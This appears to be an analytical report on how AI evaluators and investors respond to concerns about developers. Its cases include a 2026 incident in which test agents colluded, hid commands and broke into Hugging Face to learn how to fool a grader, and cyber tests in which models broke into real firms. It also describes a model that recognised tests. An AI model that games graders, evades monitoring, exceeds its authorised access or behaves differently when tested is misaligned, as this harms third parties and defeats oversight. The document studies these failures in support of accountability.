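Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace. In the Gujarat experiment, however, the researchers changed who paid the auditors and also assigned them at random, whereas OpenAI chose all four assessors and must approve each member of Transluce's team. OpenAI can screen team members for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible checks, but a company could also use them as an excuse to exclude a critic.

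Future access may matter more to evaluators than money. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not finalised the details. So Transluce will probably be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much to show it next. METR is in a similar position, because OpenAI has not yet agreed the scope of METR's second assessment.

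According to a report in *The Information* that thezvi mentions, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good otherwise. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. But thezvi thinks the assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and a firm whose main readers are the developer's own researchers is badly placed to warn anyone else.

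Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. If Faculty reported a serious problem, Accenture could find those tools harder to sell. Accenture might earn far more from those sales than from the evaluation, so even waiving the evaluation fee would do little to reassure a sceptic. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports.

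Anthropic was still working out Faculty's access and reporting terms when it announced the appointment. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, its stated policy would let it approve or block Faculty's reports for now. Faculty would also have a commercial reason to soften its criticism. Only Anthropic can give up its power to block reports, but Accenture could weaken the commercial incentive by keeping Faculty's pay and promotions separate from Accenture's sales of Anthropic's tools.

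Evaluators have tried to agree on their own minimum conditions. In September they published an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Evaluator Forum has also published a standard, AEF-1, on evaluators' minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document the terms it worked under.

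The letter asks developers to change their contracts, while a standard for describing evaluation conditions mainly helps readers compare those conditions. Such descriptions are useful even when the terms are bad, because they help readers judge how far to trust a report that finds no problems. They don't help an evaluator who has heard something it isn't allowed to repeat. Transluce's published terms give it editorial control, subject to redactions, but don't protect it if OpenAI cancels the follow-up in response to a critical report.

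### Objections to the November agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many researchers said the agreements fell well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. She argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

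Slack messages would be especially useful for checking an allegation. Test logs can show that nobody ran a test, but messages might show whether staff forgot or a manager told them to skip it. Slack also contains personal matters, legal advice and plans for products unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has legitimate reasons not to give outside evaluators access to all of it. A right to search only messages about a specific test would avoid much of that problem.

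Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support much of the criticism. Different terms can be reasonable, since a study of training needs different records from a review of tests, but they make it harder for evaluators to resist a restriction together.

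Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, recalled that during his last week there he watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary, given Altman's public commitment. All three researchers argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

thezvi raises what is probably the most important objection for anyone with an unverified concern. None of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They examine models, tests, training and monitoring. An allegation that managers overruled a safety team or left a bad result out of a document is about how people behaved, and no assessor has the job of looking into it. An assessor who hears one can reasonably say that it is outside the assignment, much as many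 auditors have said about fraud.

OpenAI replied to the criticism that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It added that assessors can ask for more contacts and for attestations. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

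The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, and no law had forced OpenAI to admit anyone. Some critics accept this, including Nathan Calvin, who called METR's assignment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why Altman promised more two months earlier. A right to ask for access also doesn't help much when OpenAI can say no, unless the evaluator can publish the refusal. Transluce can do that, and Apollo's right to explain its limitations should allow something similar.

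Apollo used that right in December, when its head of research complained publicly about access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and researchers at Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding. It is unclear whether OpenAI had cut back the access it agreed to in November or Apollo was objecting to restrictions that were there from the start. Either way, Apollo criticised OpenAI publicly while still depending on it for access, so dependence does not always keep evaluators silent. However, the complaint was relatively safe for Apollo because it knew the facts firsthand, had no source to protect and had already secured the right to discuss its access.

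## Cases: evaluators faced with concerns about AI developers

When METR and Redwood Research arrived at OpenAI in July 2026 to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had already admitted that its agents were responsible. Most concerns about AI developers are much less certain. A few months later, OpenAI and three researchers it had dismissed gave conflicting reasons for the dismissals, and outsiders had no good way to tell who was right.

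The five cases below differ widely, so they are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each: who heard what, how easily they could check it, what they did, how long it took, and what anyone established. All five became public, so they leave out any concern that everyone who heard it let drop.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, found a way to message each other, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know about this for a week. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day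 OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigate. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. It describes six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

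#### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Press reports had described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, which suggested that the agents wanted the answers, but the agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours. They feared that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer never made that check.

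#### What they could not see

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, and whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

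The day before the agreement, METR had publicly described what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this included running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would do so again.

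The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the data OpenAI gave them. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a much simpler rule. The extra material changed their understanding. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage of a project, but learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

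Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Much of this work ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the incident. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because in about 7% of them an agent had disguised a command as a different one. Every example the investigators noticed was a small trial, but they could not rule out having missed others. Their automated search had overlooked the trials by the agent that started the main message board.

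#### The redaction statement

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a high-level description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, with paraphrases of some others. On the first page, the investigators state that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing "that was important to our conclusions".

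This gave the public more information than METR and Redwood could after their pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring the same summer, when they had no right to disclose redactions independently. But the statement covers only the investigators' conclusions about seven agreed questions. It also doesn't cover changes of wording, and the investigators edited emphasis and tone in response to feedback from OpenAI that went beyond redactions.

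In a footnote, the evaluators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected judgement calls they made in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The footnote is some of the most direct evidence from AI evaluation that the hope of future access influences what evaluators publish, although it concerns how these evaluators presented a known incident, not whether they reported a rumour.

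One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The investigators thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, since OpenAI gave more access than anyone could have forced it to but still decided which parts of the story outsiders would examine. OpenAI published its own account of the rest on the same day as the investigators' report, without showing it to them beforehand or asking them to confirm it.

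### The dismissal of three safety researchers

About five weeks after the report appeared, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation. The dismissals became public in early October. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that two of the three had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

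The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's account of his firing. He says OpenAI told him in person that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had written or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes these warnings were the real reason.

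Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He invited OpenAI to send the three of them any specific concerns. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three also wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that her former colleagues would now expect to lose their jobs if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

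OpenAI denies all of this. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It also told the *Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

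OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did, which makes its account hard to test. But an employer can have good reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case, as thezvi accepts. The researchers have been more specific, but they know only what OpenAI told them and have an obvious interest in how the dispute looks.

#### What a check could settle

Both sides agree that the dismissals were related to the researchers' dealings with outside organisations, but they disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals.

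Someone with access to the records could probably answer the first question by comparing what the researchers shared with the policy in force at the time. OpenAI has the policy and the results of its investigation. METR presumably has copies of whatever Korbak sent it, so it could check part of the story without relying on either side.

The motive is unproven and much harder to establish. Even if Korbak broke a rule, he might have kept his job had he been less outspoken. To find out, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated employees who shared similar material but did not criticise the company, and only OpenAI has those records.

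Most of the outsiders whose reactions thezvi collected believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's past. They recalled Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee who says OpenAI used a pretext to dismiss him after he took security concerns to its board. If he is right, the new allegation is more plausible, but his case doesn't show what happened in this one. OpenAI's support for the letter's recommendations is also weak evidence because, as thezvi points out, the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it.

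#### What the evaluators did

No statement from METR or Redwood was found, though they may have said something privately or somewhere obscure in public. METR's confidentiality rules might also have stopped a researcher who knew that Korbak had done nothing wrong from saying so. METR also had to consider its relationship with OpenAI. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end that relationship.

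The letter also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear written rules would make a dispute like this easier to check, because an investigator could compare what somebody did with what the rules allowed. They would also help evaluators know whether an employee is taking a risk by talking to them.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's admission in July about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look through its own tests for similar incidents. The review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found that, starting in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

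All three incidents involved tests with Irregular, a security firm that runs such tests for several developers. The models were instructed to break into fictional companies, and Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access. They actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. One fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Claude broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

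Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. Two days later, Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar breach, also of a real website whose name matched a fictional target, according to OpenAI's disclosure (2026). Irregular later said it had told all the relevant developers in late July, but it was Anthropic that had told Irregular about the breaches involving Anthropic. Irregular might not have found the remaining breaches without that warning.

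| Developer | When the models broke in | When the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | May | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | May | Late July, from Irregular | First week of August |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) gives the May dates for OpenAI and Meta and describes the breaches at all four companies as a single problem at one supplier. Because the companies announced the breaches separately, it looked as if four developers had lost control of four models. This probably made the models seem more dangerous than they were, and the supplier's mistake less serious than it was.

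#### Google's seven weeks

Google's Gemini guessed the password to one company's service and used login details it found in public online records to enter the systems of two others. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought the breaches required public disclosure. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google reasoned that its safety checks had worked as intended, because Gemini stopped itself each time before doing further damage.

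The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, as saying that the company had made sure all three affected organisations knew what had happened. Google also notified the authorities, although it is unclear when it took either step. Telling the affected companies was the most urgent duty, because they could change their passwords and look for damage. But Google's reason for not telling anyone else is weak, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered real systems. The checks limited the harm but did not prevent the breach.

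Irregular was even less forthcoming. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked it on or shortly before 7 August whether the flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and gave no further details. Irregular later said it had already told Google about the breaches by then. Its contracts may well have barred it from naming a client, and it may still have been confirming the facts. Either reason would explain its answer, even if it was not relying on Google to disclose the breaches.

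#### A tester that noticed sooner

The UK's AI Security Institute had a separate incident at about the same time. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, but had not clearly told them how they were allowed to use it. On 28 July, three days after the test began, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It eventually identified 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models.

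The institute told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity, and OpenAI disclosed it the next day. Anthropic and Irregular had taken about three months to notice their first incident. Anthropic wrote that either company could have caught the problem sooner by watching the logs more closely. The difference suggests that monitoring a test live matters more than how quickly the parties report an incident.

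#### Lawmakers ask for a full list

In September, ten members of the US House of Representatives from both parties called for legislation. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they argued that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". Google's silence is a good example of this problem, although the representatives mentioned disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

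Three House Democrats also wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti* reports that they asked each company for a complete inventory of its models' attempts to access outside systems, and set a deadline of 2 October. Because they asked each company directly, none can assume the question is meant for another. But the request still relies on companies to find their own incidents, which Anthropic and Irregular had failed to do for months. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident.

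### Llama 4 and LMArena

Concerns are easier to check when the evidence is held outside the developer, as an earlier dispute shows. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed from the version it released for download. Meanwhile, an anonymous post alleged that Meta had used benchmark questions to train the models. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets.

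LMArena responded within days. It published users' prompts, the models' answers and the votes from a large set of comparisons, so that readers could judge why people had preferred the experimental version. It said Meta should have made clearer that this version was customised to appeal to users, and it changed its rules. It also added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked far lower.

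This settled whether the advertised score described the model people could download, but not whether Meta had trained on benchmark questions, because nobody outside Meta could inspect the training data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His account supports the complaint about LMArena but not the more serious allegation in the anonymous post.

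LMArena had several advantages over an embedded assessor. It owned the votes, it didn't need Meta's permission to publish them, and its reputation would have suffered if people had stopped trusting its rankings. Thousands of other people could download the model and compare it with the one on the site. Many did and complained publicly, so having so many others able to act doesn't seem to have discouraged anyone from acting.

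### Apollo declines to give an assessment

Even with no allegation to investigate, an evaluator may be unable to give the reassurance readers might expect. This happened when Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it in early 2026. Apollo saw nothing egregious in its preliminary tests, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

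Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time. It therefore gave no formal assessment. Anthropic explained why in the model's release document and warned readers not to treat Apollo's tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The explanation matters as much as the refusal, because if Anthropic had mentioned only that Apollo had tested the model, readers would probably have assumed it passed, and other evaluators might have seen less need to look. If Anthropic had left Apollo out, readers would not have known that an outside evaluator had tried and failed to reach a conclusion. However, Apollo could not delay the release, and the doubt about the model's behaviour remained when customers began to use it.

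The stated reasons are uncertainty and lack of time, and there is no sign of any others. Apollo might have reached a conclusion if it had started earlier, so the release schedule limited what it could establish.

### Did anyone leave it to somebody else?

The clearest possible case of diffusion of responsibility is the period before Anthropic discovered the breaches. Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked that the test machines were offline and read the logs, but each may have assumed that the other was doing so. Anthropic now says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is the usual remedy for this problem. But a misunderstanding about the settings would also explain why nobody looked. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would need to ask staff at both companies who they thought was responsible for watching the tests.

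Nobody raised a concern during those months, so if diffusion of responsibility contributed, it made people less likely to discover a problem rather than less likely to report one. Anthropic told the others within days of finding the breaches.

Google knew at the end of July that its models had been involved, and by early August three other developers had gone public about the same tests. Google may have thought the public already knew enough, but the reason it gave for not speaking sooner was that Gemini had done little harm, and it spoke after a newspaper had the story. A company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment would have acted the same way.

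OpenAI asked METR and Redwood by name to investigate, so they had nobody else to wait for. Their agreement and access explain the gaps in their investigation. A different risk after publication is that other people may assume the investigation covered everything, including the training incidents since May that it left out.

The dismissals are the hardest case to interpret. If METR did stay silent, it could have been leaving the matter to journalists and former employees, who were already discussing it loudly. But METR probably had evidence they lacked, so it could not reasonably expect them to check that part of the story. METR's confidentiality rules, its interest in future access, and honest doubt about OpenAI's motive are at least as plausible as explanations for its silence. None of the five cases gives good reason to prefer diffusion of responsibility over these explanations.

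| Case | Who heard what | How checkable it was | What they did | How long it took | What anyone established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | METR and Redwood learned of an attack that OpenAI had admitted | Largely, through records that OpenAI supplied; they could not run the main model | Investigated seven agreed questions and published | Four weeks from agreement to publication | How about 1,200 agents cooperated, and why about 700 attacked; not how the behaviour arose in training |
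| Three dismissals | The public heard that OpenAI had punished staff for outspokenness or for working with outsiders | A rule breach, probably; the motive, only with OpenAI's records | METR and Redwood: no statement found | Unresolved | That OpenAI dismissed them; the reason is in dispute |
| Irregular's cyber tests | Anthropic found breaches in its own logs; Irregular told other developers | Easily, once somebody read the logs | Stopped tests, told affected organisations; Google made no public announcement at first | Up to three months to notice; Google then took seven weeks to confirm publicly | That models at four developers had entered real systems because of one testing fault |
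| Llama 4 | LMArena and the public heard that Meta had tuned models for benchmarks | The ranking, easily; the training data, only by Meta | LMArena published votes and ranked the downloadable model | Days | That the advertised score came from a different version; not whether Meta trained on test questions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo saw that the model often suspected a test | Only with long further experiments | Gave no formal assessment, with reasons | Before release | That Apollo's tests could not settle whether the model was aligned |

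## Cases: investors and business partners who heard allegations

Investors and large partners can insist that an AI developer answer their questions, at least until they sign, because the developer can't easily replace an investor that is about to pay for its next data centre. Evaluators can only request answers, since the developer loses little by turning them away.

### What an investor or partner can check

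Before signing, an investor can ask for audited accounts and bank statements, call customers, have an engineer try the product, and search court records for lawsuits. The company has good reason to cooperate because it wants the money.

After signing, an investor depends on the rights in its contract, which may include regular financial accounts, a seat on the board, or an observer who attends board meetings but can't vote. An investor that pays in instalments also keeps some bargaining power. A lender can often demand its money back if the borrower breaks the terms of the loan. A business partner can test whatever it receives, but may have no right to see how the company made it.

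A partner who fears losing a deal to a rival may decide that checking the company's claims first is not worth the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deal is worth 100 to the partner if the claims are true and costs it 50 if they are false, and that there is a 20% chance they are false. Signing at once is worth 70 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50). A thorough check would avoid the loss and raise this to 80, but a rival may sign while the partner is checking. If the chance of that is p, checking first is worth 80(1 − p) on average, which is more than 70 only when p is below 12.5%.

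If the damage from false claims were 400 instead of 50, signing at once would be worth nothing on average, and the partner should check first even if a rival would probably take the deal. So a partner that ignores harm to other people, such as patients or the public, will check too rarely.

Exclusive contracts add to the pressure to sign quickly, because only one partner can get the deal. They can also leave that partner without another supplier, so it has more to lose if the allegations are true. Money the partner has spent and can't recover shouldn't affect its decision, but the executives who approved the spending may not want to learn that they were wrong.

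### Walgreens and the tests it could not run

The American company Theranos claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In 2010 the pharmacy chain Walgreens was preparing to offer these tests in its shops, and it hired Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant, to assess them. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), Hunter asked to see the laboratory when he visited Theranos, and Theranos refused. He also wanted to compare Theranos's results with an ordinary laboratory's for the same people, but he couldn't.

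Hunter told Walgreens about his doubts. An executive answered that Walgreens couldn't risk the technology being real and its rival CVS signing with Theranos instead. When Theranos objected to Hunter's questions, Walgreens stopped including him in meetings with the company. Walgreens also had a favourable opinion from scientists at Johns Hopkins University, but they had reviewed Theranos' documents without testing its device.

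Hunter had not shown that the device didn't work, and a young company can have good reasons to keep visitors out of its laboratory. But Walgreens could have made a comparison of two sets of results a condition of the deal without learning anything about how the device worked.

Walgreens began offering Theranos's tests in 2013. The *Wall Street Journal* questioned the technology in 2015. The following year, Theranos withdrew many of its results, and Walgreens ended the partnership and sued. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

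Diffusion of responsibility explains little about Walgreens's decision. The company had its own expert, a specific doubt, a simple way to resolve it and the power to refuse to sign. The opinion from Johns Hopkins may have made the doubt easier to dismiss, but the executive gave competition with CVS as the reason for going ahead.

### Builder.ai

Builder.ai was a London company that offered to build apps with the help of AI. The evidence that it misreported its sales is much stronger than the evidence that it faked its technology, though its story is often told as one long deception about AI.

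#### The allegations of 2019

Sachin Dev Duggal founded the company in 2016 as Engineer.ai. In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to documents and several current and former staff, the company did not use AI to assemble code as it claimed to. The *Journal* also reported that engineers in India and elsewhere did most of the work. Slashdot's *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy* (2019) reproduces the passage.

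A former chief business officer had made a second, less noticed allegation. He accused Duggal of keeping two sets of books and moving money to his private accounts, as well as overstating the technology. According to MoneyWeek's *Sachin Dev Duggal's Builder.ai*, the two sides later settled, so no court ruled on the accusations.

Duggal replied to the newspaper in a long post, *#BuilderPromise*. He wrote that the company had always described its method as "Human-Assisted AI" and had never claimed to automate software development. He also said that about 1% of customers had bought an app without speaking to anybody, and that the company priced every project automatically. This didn't refute the main allegation, because a company can automate its quotes while people write nearly all the code.

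Duggal also pointed to his investors. Deepcore, Lakestar and Jungle Ventures had expressed confidence in the company when the newspaper contacted them, and Lakestar said the company had been careful in how it presented its technology. He argued that investors who sat on the board and received updates of more than 90 pages deserved more weight than a dismissed employee. They probably knew more than most outsiders, but much of what they knew came from the company, and they would have lost money if other people had believed the allegation.

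#### Later investors

In May 2023, Microsoft bought a stake in Builder.ai and planned to add the company's assistant, Natasha, to Microsoft Teams. UKTN's *Microsoft backs UK coding platform Builder.ai* (2023) notes that Microsoft did not disclose the size of the stake. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested at about the same time. Builder.ai eventually raised more than $450 million and reached a valuation of about $1.5 billion.

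Nobody outside these deals seems to know what the new investors did about the old allegations. Microsoft may have examined the technology and found that it had improved since 2019. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”* draws on interviews with former staff and describes a working code generator that about 15 engineers built on GPT and Claude. Testing that product would have reassured an investor about the AI but revealed nothing about the company's accounts.

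Microsoft's investment then reassured others. Three engineers told The Pragmatic Engineer that they had noticed no warning signs, and the newsletter called Microsoft's money a strong vote of confidence. As in an information cascade, the engineers could see that Microsoft had invested but not whether it had checked the sales.

#### The missing sales

By the summer of 2024, directors were worried about gaps between the sales Builder.ai reported and its actual revenue. In February 2025 Duggal stepped down as chief executive. DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping* reports that Jungle Ventures replaced him with one of its own executives, Manpreet Ratia, and brought in an independent auditor.

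The first public correction came in March. The company confirmed that it had cut its estimate for the second half of 2024 by about 25%, and Ratia said that some sales channels had not come through, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025). The *Financial Times* later reported much larger cuts, summarised in DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*. Provisional accounts reduced sales for 2024 from $220 million to about $55 million, and for 2023 from $180 million to about $45 million.

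Viola Credit, which had lent Builder.ai $50 million, took $37 million from the company's accounts. This left $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025), and in May the company announced that it would enter insolvency.

*Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say* (Sun, Bergen and Purnell) describes documents showing that Builder.ai and VerSe, an Indian media company, billed each other for roughly equal amounts between 2021 and 2024. Unnamed sources said that in many cases neither side had supplied anything. VerSe calls this false and says outside organisations verified the services.

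Some early investors then paid MZM Analytics, a forensic firm in Mumbai, to investigate. Aaj Tak's *कैसे डूबा Builder.ai?* reports that MZM examined more than 13,000 messages, along with contracts and other records, and found that real work had been done, including an app and advertising campaigns. MZM also found faults in the accounting and criticised the company's own inquiry for not reviewing all 67 gigabytes of data it had collected and not interviewing VerSe. The investors who paid for the report may have wanted a less embarrassing explanation, but others could check its evidence of finished work against the app and the advertisements.

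Even if every sale to VerSe was fake, these sales can't explain most of the shortfall. They came to about $60 million over four years, while the corrections for 2023 and 2024 alone removed $300 million.

| Claim | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Builder.ai overstated its sales | The company acknowledged discrepancies; provisional accounts cut two years' sales by about 75% | Nothing substantial, though the published figures are provisional |
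| In 2019, people did most of the coding credited to AI | Documents and staff cited by the *Wall Street Journal* | The company said it had always disclosed the human work |
| Builder.ai and VerSe billed each other for work that neither did | Documents and unnamed sources cited by Sun and colleagues | VerSe's denial; MZM's evidence of real work |
| 700 engineers in India posed as an AI | A post on X that many outlets repeated | Former engineers' accounts of a working code generator |
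| Duggal kept two sets of books in 2019 | A former executive's allegation | The parties settled without a ruling |

Nobody has publicly shown who inflated the sales or whether they did it deliberately. US prosecutors demanded the company's accounts and customer list, but no report of charges was found. According to Aaj Tak, the Delhi High Court cancelled an arrest warrant for Duggal in a separate Indian investigation and noted that investigators had treated him as a witness, not a suspect.

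#### What the investors could have done

The 2019 allegation about the accounts was the more useful warning, although it doesn't show that the 2023 sales figures were wrong. A later investor could have picked a sample of large customers, asked each what it had paid, and compared the answers with bank statements. This would have caught customers who didn't exist or had paid less than Builder.ai claimed. It might have missed a deal in which Builder.ai and a customer really did pay each other for nothing, unless the investor had also looked at what Builder.ai was buying.

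With so many investors, each could assume another had done this. Smaller investors in a round often rely on the lead investor. However, no public record shows that any of Builder.ai's investors reasoned this way.

One investor may also have known more than it could act on. MZM found that an investor's board observer was deeply involved in decisions about revenue, staff and replies to auditors, despite having no formal authority. In a WhatsApp message, the observer commented on a $7 million revenue gap in the second quarter of 2024. This makes it less likely that managers kept every investor uninformed, but it doesn't show that the observer knew the sales were false.

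The lender had fewer reasons to wait because it would not share in any future growth and could take its money back without persuading the other investors. MZM blames the seizure on a debt to the software company Talkdesk, not on the business with VerSe. Ratia reportedly knew about the debt in December 2024 but did not disclose it to investors and lenders for months. The seizure protected Viola but left the company unable to continue. Other investors who discovered a problem would have had to worry that raising it might cause the same kind of collapse.

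Builder.ai was also a private company, so short sellers could not bet against its shares. iLearningEngines, another AI company, listed in April 2024 and reached a value of $1.5 billion before a short seller questioned its revenue. It filed for bankruptcy that December. Stempel, in *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud*, reports that prosecutors charged two former executives in 2026 and alleged that at least 90% of its 2023 revenue was invented. Those charges are unproven, but within months of the listing, someone who could profit from finding problems had examined the company's accounts, whereas Builder.ai's investors all stood to gain from its success.

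### OpenAI's board and its investors

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider, and had built OpenAI's models into its own products. But it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

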